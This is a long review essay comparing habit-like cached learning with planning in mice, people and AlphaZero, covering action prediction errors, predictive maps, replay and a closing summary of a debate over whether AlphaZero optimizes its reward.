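Bogacz predicted that dopamine neurons supplying the dorsolateral striatum would respond most to movements that were not yet habitual. Greenstreet and colleagues found this pattern in the tail of the striatum, but in the part of the dorsolateral striatum just in front of it they recorded responses to reward. So it is still unclear whether rats' lever-pressing habits, which need the dorsolateral striatum, depend on action prediction errors. Greenstreet and colleagues think they may, because other groups have recorded movement-related dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum.

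### Reward learning as the teacher

Greenstreet and colleagues combined the two kinds of learning in a model. One part, trained by reward prediction errors, has a critic that predicts reward and an actor that selects actions. The other part, trained by action prediction errors, represents the tail. The model adds the two parts' scores for each action, plus some noise, and takes the action with the highest total.

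The repetition part alone began by going left and right equally often and stayed at chance. The reward part alone learned the task, and the two parts together learned it faster. The combination had no advantage at first, because there was nothing useful to repeat until reward learning had begun to favour the correct port. Similarly, the mice with lesions kept up with the controls early on and then fell behind.

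To explain why expert mice depend on the tail, the researchers made the actor's preferences fade with time in their model. Control then passed to the repetition part without the separate mechanism that Daw and colleagues' theory uses to compare the two. They tested this by using light to silence neurons in the tail of eight mice at different stages of training. Silencing made no significant difference early in training. Its effect began to increase consistently once the mice chose correctly on more than about 65 per cent of trials, and it was largest in experts.

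The trained model still contains a value, the critic's prediction of how much reward each sound will bring. But the model's actions come mainly from a store that was trained without reward.

### Repetition in people

Some of the human evidence comes from a task in which people learn by trial and error which of three keys goes with each picture. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants in total. People learned the keys for two to six pictures at a time, so working memory could handle the small sets but not the large ones.

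Collins looked at people's mistakes. Each picture had two wrong keys, and someone who learns from failure should avoid the one they have already tried. People did this when there were few pictures, but in four of the five datasets that included six pictures, their errors at that number no longer depended on which wrong key had failed before. In two datasets, when people made errors late in learning with the most pictures, they tended to press the wrong key they had already pressed more often.

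Models that combined working memory with ordinary reward learning could not reproduce this. The best model combined working memory with a slow process that strengthened the chosen key after both correct and incorrect feedback:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1 − H(s,a)]

This is the action prediction error rule for the action taken. It also outperformed the alternatives in the dataset of 34 participants where feedback was unreliable. In a simulated choice between two options, the slow process alone performed at chance. When it shared control of the choices with a memory of the last outcome for each option, it learned a good policy from that memory, without any planning.

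The fitted process may still have depended partly on outcomes. In the winning model for the six datasets with reliable feedback, α could be smaller after an error than after a success, and if it was, rewarded actions would strengthen faster. Collins also could not rule out a model that combined working memory, habit and reward learning, which fitted worse but could reproduce the pattern of errors.

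The preregistered study *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) separated repetition from value more directly. Over five days, 213 people chose between shapes worth different numbers of points. Some shapes were worth the same, but people chose one more often because it usually appeared beside a worse shape, while the other usually appeared beside a better one. In the final test, a one-standard-deviation difference in past choice frequency raised the odds of choosing a shape by about 25 per cent (b = 0.222). The same difference in value raised them more than ninefold (b = 2.258).

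The often-chosen shape had also usually been the better of the two on screen, so people may have learned that it was a "winner". A second task avoids this problem. A frame marked which of two figures people should select, and it marked one of them on 80 per cent of trials. People earned nothing for their selections. After 600 trials they were free to choose, and they again preferred the figure they had selected more often, but the effect was smaller and only just significant (b = 0.144, p = 0.039).

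Repetition did not make people like the shapes or figures any more, which suggests that it did not affect choices by raising their value. But the registered comparison of models for the points task favoured reward learning with no repetition term. An unplanned comparison instead favoured a model that traded off the influence of repetition against that of reward. Repetition probably does affect people's choices without changing value, but its effect is small where rewards differ.

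The effect of repetition may be larger when people have to hurry. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, gave 60 people 600 milliseconds to press a key for each target on a screen. In some blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions. Models in which the sequence's influence grew with repetition fitted the data best. People also suppressed the habit when it led to the less rewarding of two targets and used it when it led to the better one.

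### Whether values have really gone

Some evidence still favours cached values. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) reports that people in a version of the two-step choice task use them alongside planned sequences of actions. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) reports mixed evidence from people choosing among four options. Their learning about the option they had just chosen amounted to remembering its last reward, but the values of the other options changed gradually.

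Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, make a more general objection. Some researchers had hoped to remove values from models of behaviour by switching to policy gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly. Fox and Loewenstein reply that such a learner can act without values but needs them to learn. On average, its policy changes in proportion to

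Q(s,a) × ∇ log π(a|s)

The second factor is the direction that makes the action more likely, and Q(s,a) determines how far to move in that direction. The learner needs an estimate of Q, but it can compute one from the rewards that followed the action and discard it after one use.

They are concerned with policy gradient methods, but the formula also shows what the mouse rule leaves out. For a policy that keeps one adjustable preference per action and converts the preferences into probabilities with a softmax, the second factor is taken(a) − π(a|s), which is an action prediction error. A policy gradient learner multiplies this error by the value of what it did. A learner that only repeats itself omits that value, so it needs something else to direct its choices towards reward, such as the critic and actor in Greenstreet and colleagues' model or working memory in Collins's.

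Part of the dispute over whether habits store values therefore comes from confusing whether a learner needs values during training with whether it uses them to choose actions. A learner that needs values during training may still choose actions by their strengths alone. A change in reward can then correct its values at once without changing its behaviour.

### What the mouse task did not test

Greenstreet and colleagues note that models of this kind would explain why habits survive devaluation, but they report no devaluation test. Their task is poorly suited to one. Both ports gave water, so a mouse that had drunk its fill would have less reason to start a trial but no reason to switch ports. Pairing each sound with a different drink would allow a proper test. If one drink were then made unwanted, mice that relied on the tail of the striatum should keep responding to the sound paired with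 it, while mice in which that region didn't work should respond less.

The experiment also does not show that planning chose the actions that the tail came to store. Each sound went with one port and the water followed a single movement, so the mice could have learned the task by trial and error, as the teacher in the model does. Silencing the dorsomedial striatum did not help to settle this, because the researchers did it in expert mice, after control had apparently passed to the tail. To show that the tail can distil planning, they would need a task in which mice have to work out the correct port from facts learned separately. They would then need to block planning after many repetitions and see whether the mice still chose that port.

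## People who adjust to new rewards better than to new routes

Searching and reading from a predictive map both adjust when only a reward changes, so devaluing a food cannot show which method an animal uses. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues reported two experiments on people in which they changed routes as well as rewards. Participants adjusted somewhat better to new rewards than to new routes, as expected if they relied partly on a predictive map. Later experiments found the same difference but raised doubts about its cause.

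### Two experiments on changed rewards and changed routes

In the first experiment, participants watched pictures and classified each as a face, a scene or an object, which kept them attentive. The pictures formed two chains of three that ended in different rewards. After this learning phase, participants rated on a continuous scale which opening picture led to more reward. In the relearning phase, each chain began at its middle picture. In some games the two rewards had swapped places, while in others each middle picture now led to the other chain's last picture. Participants then rated the opening pictures again. Both changes reversed the correct rating by the same amount.

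Momennejad and colleagues recruited 69 people. They excluded four who did not learn the task in the time allowed and seven who classified fewer than 80 per cent of the pictures correctly, leaving 58. Each person played eight games with swapped rewards, eight with swapped links and four in which nothing changed.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* reports that people's preferences changed by an average of 0.52 after reward swaps and 0.45 after link swaps, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete reversal). The gap is small but statistically reliable (t = 2.89, p < 0.01). Comparing reward swaps with games without changes gives a much larger t of 10.148. Preferences did not shift reliably in the unchanged games, so forgetting and careless answers cannot explain the shifts after swaps. People also took longer to answer after link swaps than after reward swaps (t = 2.08, p < 0.05).

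The second experiment used choices instead of ratings. Online participants steered a figure through the rooms of a castle, choosing first between two middle rooms and then between doors to end rooms with different rewards. They completed 39 learning trials, then nine relearning trials that never started in the first room, and finally a test with a single choice in the first room. Of 115 people, 27 failed to learn the best actions in at least one game, leaving 88.

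Each person played four games. In the reward game, the end room that people would expect to reach through the less attractive middle room became the richest. In the transition game, the available doors changed, so only the less attractive middle room led to the richest end room. In the policy game, the poorest end room became the richest, so people had to change their choices in both the first and middle rooms. In the control game, the best first choice stayed the same.

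The odds of switching correctly were about 2.2 times as high in the reward game as in the transition game (z = 2.85), and about 1.9 times as high as in the policy game (z = 2.61). The transition and policy games did not differ reliably (z = 0.56). People switched far more in all three games than in the control game.

### Why no single method fits

Values stored at the starting point would have failed every test, and full search would have handled all the changes equally well, provided it had learned them. A combination of the two methods would adjust only partly, but as much to new routes as to new rewards, so it does not produce the asymmetry either.

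A predictive map does produce an asymmetry, because it adjusts fully to new rewards and not at all to new routes. On its own, though, it predicts too large a difference, since participants clearly did adjust to new routes. Momennejad and colleagues therefore combined a map with search:

rating = w × (value from the map) + (1 − w) × (value from search)

Here w is the weight on the map. This hybrid fitted the results of both experiments, whereas neither part did so alone.

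The averages from the first experiment give a rough estimate of w. A reward swap changes both terms, while a link swap changes only the search term, so the link-swap effect divided by the reward-swap effect should be about 1 − w. Dividing 0.45 by 0.52 gives a weight of 0.87 for search and 0.13 for the map. This assumes that whatever kept people from fully reversing their preferences affected both kinds of game equally, but it suggests that the map had only a minor influence on these ratings. The averages can't show whether everyone used the map a little or a few people relied on it heavily.

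The slower answers after link swaps could mean that people turn to search when they most need it, or that they have one map and do extra work to repair it.

### Three ways to maintain a map

Russek and colleagues developed several ways to maintain a predictive map while trying to explain why experiments had linked dopamine to flexible choices as well as to habits. The link to flexible choices was puzzling because a standard planner doesn't use a prediction error about long-run reward. It learns what happens one step ahead and computes the rest at the time of choice.

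A map can learn from prediction errors about places. After a step from s to s′, the learner updates the whole row of visits it expects from s:

M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + α[1(s′) + γM(s′,·) − M(s,·)]

The term 1(s′) is a row with a 1 at s′ and zeros elsewhere.

The learner can also use an ordinary reward prediction error, δ, to learn what each place is worth. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* gives the rule:

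w(s′) ← w(s′) + αδM(s,s′)

Here w(s′) is the estimated reward at s′. A surprise at s changes these estimates most for the places the learner expects to visit soonest and most often. The same kind of signal that trains cached values can therefore also help the learner adjust its choices to new rewards.

As described in the first section, a map that learns only in this way can handle a new reward in a familiar maze (Tolman's latent-learning problem) but not a new barrier (his detour problem).

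The second method recomputes the map just before a choice. The learner stores a table T, which gives the probability of moving from each place to each other place in one step under its current policy. The map then has to satisfy

M = T + γTM

The expected visits from a place equal the visit to the next place plus the discounted visits expected from there. Solving this equation gives M = (I − γT)⁻¹T, where I is the identity matrix. Computing M this way solves both of Tolman's problems but not the policy test, because T reflects the learner's old habits. It also takes much of the time that caching was meant to save.

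The third method, replay, repairs the stored map in the time between choices. In the example from the first section, Left led to A and then to X, worth 4, while Right led to B and then to Z, worth 5. Suppose A now leads to Z and B leads to X, and the learner has corrected its rows for A and B but not for Start. It then replays the two first steps, Left to A and Right to B, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting.

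| Replays of each first step | Value of Left | Value of Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 4.875 | 4.125 |

After one replay the learner is indifferent, and after two it prefers Left. A short rest could therefore leave someone's preferences partly adjusted, as they were in the first experiment.

If the reward at Y rises instead, the learner also has to use the new best action at A during replay. When it replays Left, it looks up that action, finds that it leads to Y, and copies an expected visit to Y into the row for Left. With replay, the learner can therefore pass the policy test and solve both of Tolman's problems.

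When the replayed steps come from a world model, replay distils that model into a cache. It combines two facts from the model, that Left leads to A and that A now leads to Z, into a stored prediction that Left leads to Z. The learner can then use that prediction without working through the steps again.

### Searching through memories

People might also show the asymmetry without storing a table of expected visits. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a neural network that stores each picture it sees as a separate memory, together with the reward and a "context", a fading blend of earlier pictures. To value an opening picture, the network searches through these memories. It retrieves the ones that match the picture, adds the reward they contain, updates the context and uses the updated context to retrieve what comes next.

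The network keeps its old memories after a change and sometimes retrieves one instead of a newer one. Swapped links make this more likely. During learning, the memory of a chain's last picture includes traces of both the opening and middle pictures. Relearning starts in the middle of the chain, so the new memory has no trace of the opening picture. When the network later starts from the opening picture, that trace gives the old memory an extra point of similarity. Swapped rewards do not create this problem because the order of the pictures stays the same.

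In 58 simulated runs, the network's preferences changed by 0.52 after reward swaps and 0.34 after link swaps. People's preferences also changed more after reward swaps, but the gap was only 0.07, compared with 0.18 in the network. The simulation covered the passive task, so it doesn't show whether the same mechanism explains why people had difficulty in the policy game.

The network's contexts also contain much the same long-range information as a predictive map, because they record which pictures tended to come before which others, with distant ones counting less. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that one mechanism could serve as both map and search than it is evidence against stored long-range associations.

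### Learning rewards faster than routes

Momennejad and colleagues had two reasons to doubt the simpler explanation that people do search, but learn a new route more slowly than a new reward. In the first experiment, participants did not reach the learning criterion any earlier after reward swaps than after link swaps. In the policy game of the second experiment, only a reward changed, yet people did about as badly as with new routes.

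The policy game was the stronger argument, but its result did not hold up in a larger experiment. Musial and colleagues analyzed data from 520 people who drank alcohol, half of them at risky levels according to a questionnaire. They had complete data from 666 people but excluded 54 whose group changed when they repeated the questionnaire and 92 who had not learned the best path. Participants moved through ten rooms, looking for cash in a virtual apartment or collecting drinks in a virtual bar.

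Each environment began with 24 learning trials, the first four of which took participants once along each possible path. In the nine relearning trials that followed, participants started partway through the environment. In the test, they made five attempts from the first room without seeing the results.

| | Castle task, 2017 | Apartment and bar task, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 88 | 520 |
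| New reward compared with new route | Odds of switching 2.2 times as high | Odds of switching 25 times as high |
| New best action compared with new route | No reliable difference | Odds of switching 20 times as high |
| New reward compared with new best action | Odds of switching 1.9 times as high | No reliable difference |

The sizes of these odds are not directly comparable, because the two analyses treat differences between people differently. In the larger study, people handled a new reward just as well when reaching it required an unfamiliar choice along the way as when it did not. A planner that learns rewards faster than routes can do this, but a map of trained habits cannot.

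A map built on random choices instead of trained habits can do this too. Musial and colleagues think that the four guided trials may have taught people such a map. If so, people must have learned it unusually quickly. If the map starts empty, the step-by-step rule above adds only the second room to the first room's row after one trip along a path, because the second room's own row is still empty. People might have learned the one-step connections first and then computed the map from them, which would be a form of distillation. Or they might have linked each room to all the earlier rooms on the path at once.

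The researchers had predicted that people would do worse when a new reward called for a new best action, which would have ruled out such a planner. People did not do worse. The researchers turned to the map of random choices only after seeing the results, and the data only weakly favour it. The map's best version, which also used cached values and tracked only four likely places for rewards, averaged 125.8 on a measure where lower is better. A planner that learned rewards faster, also combined with cached values, averaged 130.9. Each average had a standard error of about 2.3.

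Response times do not settle the question either. People answered faster after new routes (552 milliseconds) than after new rewards (599 milliseconds), the opposite of the 2017 result. Musial and colleagues see this as evidence for a map, since search should take effort after either change, while a new route would leave both the map's row for the first room and its list of rewards unchanged. But the choice would also be familiar and easy for a planner that had not yet learned the new route, or for someone repeating an old choice out of habit.

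Giving people more relearning trials, as Musial and colleagues suggest, would be a better test. Suppose that on each trial a planner closes 30 per cent of the gap between the expected and observed outcomes. It would give the new route a probability of 0.66 after three trials and 0.97 after ten. Extra trials that begin partway through would not correct a predictive map's predictions from the first room, unless people also used replay.

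New rewards had a smaller advantage over new routes in the bar, the alcohol setting. The odds of switching there were about nine times as high after new rewards as after new routes, compared with 73 times in the apartment. The model's estimates suggest that people relied a little less on the map in the bar (0.63 against 0.69) and more on cached values. Risky drinkers did not show a larger advantage for new rewards than other drinkers in either setting, though the researchers had expected them to.

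### Early exploration and the map it leaves

If a few guided trials can determine what someone's map contains, early exploration should affect later learning. Some evidence for this comes from a maze experiment in which rats explored without food before experimenters introduced a reward. The rats later learned the route better if their exploratory trials had ended at the future food location than if they had been removed from arbitrary places. Both groups learned better than rats that had not explored.

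Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, reproduced this pattern with simulated agents that used replay to train a predictive map. The agents had 50 trials without reward, then 50 with it. Those whose exploration had ended at the future goal learned faster than those that had explored at random, been led to the wrong place or not explored at all. A planner that already knew every connection in the maze would have gained nothing from ending its exploratory trials at the goal.

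Some of the advantage may come from the simulation's setup. When a trial ended at a goal, the researchers also replayed steps from the goal to itself, to represent the time a rat spends confined there. This adds expected visits to the goal whatever route the agent took. The results show that a map could explain the rats' behaviour, but a rat that planned and had learned more about the area near the goal might behave the same way.

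### Evidence from changing rewards alone

The castle task provided only one test choice per game. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, gave 100 people a 200-round task in which the routes never changed. In each round, participants chose one of two islands and then one of two boats there. Each boat had a hidden probability of carrying treasure. Between rounds, one of the four boats came to the participant's home island, and the participant saw whether it carried treasure.

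This visit could affect the next choice of island only if the person knew which island the boat belonged to, because the visit involved no island choice whose cached value could be updated. Search assigns an island the value of its better boat, so a good result from one boat matters mainly if the other has been doing badly. A predictive map weights each boat by how often the person has chosen it, so the result matters mainly if it comes from the boat they usually take.

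People's choices showed both patterns. The effect associated with search was 0.74 log odds, and the effect associated with the map was 0.38. After accounting for both, Kahn and Daw found no remaining general effect of the news. Slow learning of new routes cannot explain the map pattern here, since the boats never changed islands.

The researchers also changed the boats' rewards in ways that made a map either helpful or misleading. For example:

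| | Island A, boats 1 and 2 | Island B, boats 1 and 2 | Better island | Island favoured by a map of old choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 15%, 85% | 32.5%, 67.5% | A | A |
| After a helpful change | 32.5%, 67.5% | 15%, 85% | B | B |
| After a misleading change | 67.5%, 32.5% | 85%, 15% | B | A |

A person who has learned to take boat 2 on both islands can keep taking it after the helpful change. After the misleading change, a map based on that habit gives 32.5 per cent for island A and 15 per cent for island B, and it leaves out the best boat.

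Kahn and Daw estimated that the map accounted for 0.60 of the combined influence of map and search after helpful changes, and 0.34 after misleading ones. The influence of cached values did not change significantly. So people seem to search more when their map has become unreliable. The map's estimated share was lower after misleading changes for 93 of the 100 participants, but the statistical method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which can make people look more alike than they are.

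The boats in this task are only one step from the islands, so someone could look ahead one step, assume they would pick their usual boat, and produce the map pattern without having stored any long-range prediction. The results are therefore good evidence that people's predictions depend on their own habits, but weaker evidence that they cache predictions about distant places. Momennejad and colleagues' chains of pictures test longer predictions, but the effect there was small.

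Nor does a mixture of map-like and search-like choices have to come from two systems. Kahn and Daw also fitted a model with a single calculation, which in this task gives an island the value

V = λ log[sum over boats of p × exp(r/λ)]

where p is how often the person chooses a boat, r is its expected reward and λ is an adjustable setting. Suppose someone has chosen two boats equally often, and their expected rewards are 0.85 and 0.15. With a very large λ, the island is worth 0.50, the average that a map would give. At λ = 1 it is worth 0.56, and at λ = 0.1 it is worth 0.78, much closer to the 0.85 that search would find.

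Lowering λ brings the calculation closer to search but requires larger numbers. The biggest exponential in the sum is about 2.3 at λ = 1 and about 4,900 at λ = 0.1, and Kahn and Daw suggest that representing such values precisely would take a lot of the brain's resources. In their data, the estimated λ was lower after misleading changes than after helpful ones. So when their habits became a poor guide, people may have made the same calculation more precise instead of switching from a map to a separate planner.

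## AlphaZero's policy head and value head

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, searches before every move and trains a neural network on the results. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* how the program started from random play, knowing only the rules, and learned by playing against itself. After nine hours of training on chess, it won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine.

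AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each move, and the value head estimates the game's result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program uses both to guide its search. The network caches both a policy and state values, and the two heads learn from different targets.

### One training cycle

Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations. In training, each search consisted of 800 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree, always taking the move with the highest score. Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, give the formula:

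score(a) = Q(a) + c × p(a) × √N / [1 + N(a)]

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a. p(a) is the policy head's probability for that move, called the prior. N(a) is the number of simulations that have taken the move, N is the number that have passed through the position, and c sets how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 80 visits and an average of 0.30, so its score is 0.30 + 6/81, or 0.37. Move B has a prior of 0.2, 9 visits and an average of 0.25, so its score is 0.25 + 2/10, or 0.45. The search tries B next, even though A has the higher average. If that simulation ends at a position worth −0.5, B's average drops to 0.175 and its score to 0.36, and the search goes back to A.

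A simulation stops when it reaches a position that is new to the tree. The value head evaluates the position, and the program includes this estimate in the average value of each move that led there, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result instead. It uses the rules of the game to determine the position after each move, so the rules serve as its world model.

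After the last simulation, the program divides the number of simulations that went through each available move by the total. A move with 560 of the 800 visits gets a probability of 0.70. In training games, the program samples its move from these probabilities, written π. It also adds noise to the priors at the start of each search so that its games vary.

When the game ends, the program labels every position in it with the visit probabilities π from that position's search and the final result z. It then adjusts the network to reduce

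loss = (z − v)² − sum over a of π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here v is the value head's estimate. The first term pulls v towards the game's result, and the second pulls the policy head's probabilities towards the search's. The updated network guides the next games, whose searches should be better and so provide better targets. For chess, Silver and colleagues repeated this over 44 million games and 700,000 updates.

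### The error that trains the policy head

The network first gives each move a raw score, or logit, ℓ(a), and then converts the logits to probabilities:

p(a) = exp ℓ(a) / sum over b of exp ℓ(b)

Putting this into the policy part of the loss, and using the fact that the visit probabilities add up to 1, gives

policy loss = log[sum over b of exp ℓ(b)] − sum over b of π(b)ℓ(b)

When ℓ(a) changes slightly, the first term changes at the rate p(a) and the second at the rate −π(a). The gradient is therefore

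∂(policy loss)/∂ℓ(a) = p(a) − π(a)

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes each logit in proportion to π(a) − p(a). For example:

| Move | Policy head's probability | Visits out of 800 | Search's probability | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 160 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 560 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| C | 0.20 | 80 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

This push has the same form as the action prediction error from the mouse experiments. If every simulation had gone through B, π would be 1 for B and 0 for the others, and the push would be the action taken minus the action predicted. Because AlphaZero copies the search's probabilities, the push also reflects how the search ranked the moves AlphaZero didn't play. The network uses the same weights for all positions, so a correction in one position also affects others, unlike in a table of action strengths.

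The game's result does not appear in this gradient. If the program reaches the same position in two games and its searches produce the same visit counts, both games push the policy head in the same direction, even if the program won one and lost the other. Reward affects the policy head only through the average values that guided the search.

The policy head also influences the search that trains it. The search's scores include the head's priors, so moves the head already favours tend to receive more visits. Search can override a prior, as it did for move A in the table, but only when the values favour another move.

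### What the value head learns

The value head learns to predict how the game turns out when both players search before every move, rather than to copy the search's own evaluation. Suppose the search's average for a position is +0.3, but the program wins 80 per cent of the games it plays from there and loses the rest. The average result is +0.6, and the value head's estimate should settle near that.

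Only the policy head distils search directly. The value head learns from search indirectly, because search chose the moves that led to the game's result. It therefore estimates the value of a state under the search-guided policy, not under the policy head playing alone.

This causes a problem that Willemsen and colleagues tried to fix. The results come from games with deliberate randomness, but in competition the program simply plays the most-visited move. A position that is excellent with careful play may therefore get a poor value because the training games included careless moves. Willemsen and colleagues compared four targets:

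| Name of the target | What the value head learns to predict |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero's original | The final result of the training game |
| Soft-Z | The search's average value for the position |
| A0C | The search's average value after its most-visited move |
| A0GB | The value at the end of the line formed by the most-visited moves |

The first experiment used a corridor of eight squares with a reward of 0.1 at the far end. On every square, the agent could also leave by one side for a reward of 0 or by the other for −1. The agent should always keep going, but random moves along the way make continuing look worse than leaving immediately. After 40,000 games, only the agent trained with A0GB preferred to keep going on every square.

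On Connect Four and a small version of the board game Breakthrough, all three alternatives learned faster than the original target and ended up stronger, with little difference between them. Willemsen and colleagues had tuned the exploration settings for the original target, so the comparison did not favour the alternatives. But they used small games and only 100 simulations per move in training, so the advantage may not carry over to full-scale chess. Still, the experiment shows that a program of this kind can distil search's evaluations in addition to its move choices.

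A network can also store action values. *Three-Head Neural Network Architecture for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) adds a third head that estimates the value of each move in the board game Hex. Recorded games show the result of only one move per position, so the training fills in some of the others using the fact that every move from a lost position leads to a position the opponent can win. With the extra head, the search could use a move's value without evaluating the position it leads to, and it consistently beat versions with two heads.

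### Strength with one head and with search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how well AlphaZero plays with each head alone. They also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that builds on AlphaZero. The Elo ratings below come from a tournament in which each pair of players played 400 games. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76 per cent. To solve a puzzle, a player must find the whole sequence of correct moves.

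| | AlphaZero, Elo | AlphaZero, puzzles solved | Leela, Elo | Leela, puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy head only | 1777 | 56.1% | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Value head only | 1992 | 82.0% | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Search with 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% | 2858 | 99.6% |

In both programs, the value head alone plays better than the policy head alone, but it has the advantage of looking one move ahead, which play from state values requires. Ruoss and colleagues' own networks play from state values by trying every legal move, evaluating the resulting positions and choosing the one that is worst for the opponent. AlphaZero's value-only player must do something equivalent. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so this player evaluates about 30 positions per move, while the policy player needs one pass through the network. Because of this difference, the ratings don't show which head stores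 more knowledge.

AlphaZero with 400 simulations is rated 693 points above its policy head and 478 points above its value-only version, and the 478-point gap implies an expected score of about 94 per cent. The policy head was trained on searches with 800 simulations, so it plays much worse than the searches it learned from, and distillation has not made search redundant at this network size.

A better network can replace some search. Leela's policy head, with no lookahead, is rated only 178 points below AlphaZero with search. Leela's network and training differ from AlphaZero's in more than one way, so we can't tell from this comparison what made its policy head better.

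### Reversing the score after training

Suppose that after training, the pieces still move as before, but a player who delivers checkmate now loses the game. The programmers give the search the new scoring rule and do not change the network. Only the rewards have changed, but almost every later choice should change too, so this is also a policy revaluation.

Consider one move with 100 visits. Five simulations reach finished games that the program used to win, and the other 95 stop at unfinished positions that the value head rates at +0.8. Before and after the reversal, the move's average is:

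before: (95 × 0.8 + 5 × 1) / 100 = 0.81

after: (95 × 0.8 − 5 × 1) / 100 = 0.71

If play continued as before, the move would now be worth about −0.81. The search still rates it as very good because 95 per cent of its information comes from cached results under the old scoring. The average would fall below zero only if at least 45 of the 100 simulations reached finished games. The smaller drop in the average could still change the choice if another move averaged, say, 0.75.

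The example also holds the visit counts fixed. An actual search would shift visits away from checkmates that now score −1 and towards unfinished positions still estimated at +0.8, so the average could stay even closer to its old value. AlphaZero would probably play towards a winning position as before and then avoid giving checkmate.

| Player with an unchanged network | Effect of the reversal on its next move |
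|---|---|
| Policy head only | None |
| Value head with one move of lookahead | None, unless a move ends the game and the program scores it by the rules |
| Search with a few hundred simulations | Small, except near the end of a game |
| Search to the end of every line | The player plays for the new score |

More simulations would help by reaching more finished games. Willemsen and colleagues note that the search's value for a position converges to its true value as the number of simulations approaches infinity. In an endgame with few possible continuations, a practical number of simulations might get close to the true value. In the opening, the search would mostly replace outdated estimates with other outdated estimates, of positions a few moves later.

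The averaging in AlphaZero's search also slows the correction. If the next 900 simulations of the move all ended at −1, its average would fall only to −0.83, because the first 100 would still count. Silver and colleagues point out that averaging lets the network's errors cancel out, whereas the minimax search in traditional chess programs can carry the largest error to the current position. Errors cancel when they point in different directions, but after a reversal the estimates for every position that used to be good are wrong in the same direction, so averaging them does not help.

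Search does not change the network, however long it runs. To correct the network, the program has to train on new games under the new scoring. The value head would then receive large corrections. For example, if it rates a position at +0.8 and the game's result is −1, the error is −1.8. Every position in the game gets the final result as its target, so the correction does not have to spread back one step at a time, as it does in temporal-difference learning.

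The value head would adjust much more slowly here if it were trained on the soft-Z target, which is the search's average value for the position. If that average were 0.71, the error would be only −0.09. Training on the search's evaluation may speed up ordinary learning, but it also teaches the value head any outdated estimates the search relied on.

The policy head would change little until new values redirect the search. It is trained to match the search's visit frequencies, and while the search still relies on the old values, those frequencies stay close to the policy head's own probabilities. The habit system in Bogacz's model similarly lags behind its teacher.

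Early retraining might also go wrong if both players avoid delivering checkmate. Many games could then reach the maximum length, which AlphaZero scores as a draw, and the first corrections would pull the old estimates towards 0 instead of reversing them.

A programmer who knew about the reversal could multiply the value head's output by −1, which would give the correct values for the old style of play under the new scoring. Those values would still describe games in which both players try to deliver checkmate, much as a predictive map describes old habits, but search could start to improve on them.

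For other goal changes, the value head's old estimates can't be converted into new ones. Suppose White now needs only a draw, so a draw scores +1, the same as a win. One position always leads to a draw, while another leads to a white win half the time and a loss half the time. The value head rates both at 0. Under the new scoring, the first is worth 1 and the second is still worth 0, but the old ratings don't distinguish them. A network that predicted wins, draws and losses separately would keep the information needed to rescore both positions, much as a predictive map keeps separate predictions for each place.

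These consequences follow from the algorithm and are not experimental results. Silver, Willemsen, Ruoss and their colleagues do not report reversing the score of a trained network. The *'AlphaGo' directory* on Gwern Branwen's website lists a 2020 paper by Tomašev and colleagues that used AlphaZero to explore alternative rules for chess, and a 2021 paper by Soemers and colleagues on variants of games. But a program that learns a variant from scratch has no outdated cache. A direct test would keep a trained network fixed, reverse the score that the search receives at finished games, and compare the program's moves at several search depths.

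### Whether AlphaZero optimizes its reward

The reversed score helps with a dispute about what AlphaZero is trying to achieve. The dispute began with *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), which criticizes several common arguments that AI could cause a global catastrophe. One is that reinforcement learning typically creates systems that seek to maximize reward. Turner, an AI safety researcher, replies that in modern methods reward is a tool for controlling how strongly training changes the network. In this view, a trained system may behave in ways that earned reward without having reward as its goal.

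In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Branwen objected that Turner's argument leaves out programs that plan, such as AlphaZero. Turner answered that it applies to AlphaZero too, because training a value estimate on a reward signal and then searching with that estimate does not necessarily make the signal the whole system's goal. The system might instead pursue something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. Turner would agree that reward was the target if most of the system's optimization came from searching on the reward directly, but did not think this was true of AlphaZero.

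Branwen replied that with enough simulations the search converges on the true game tree, where every line ends in the true reward. The search will stop capturing pieces wherever it finds that captures don't help to win. It eventually corrects errors in the network's estimates, so Branwen sees the network as only a cache for the search, and thinks a cache doesn't change what the search calculates.

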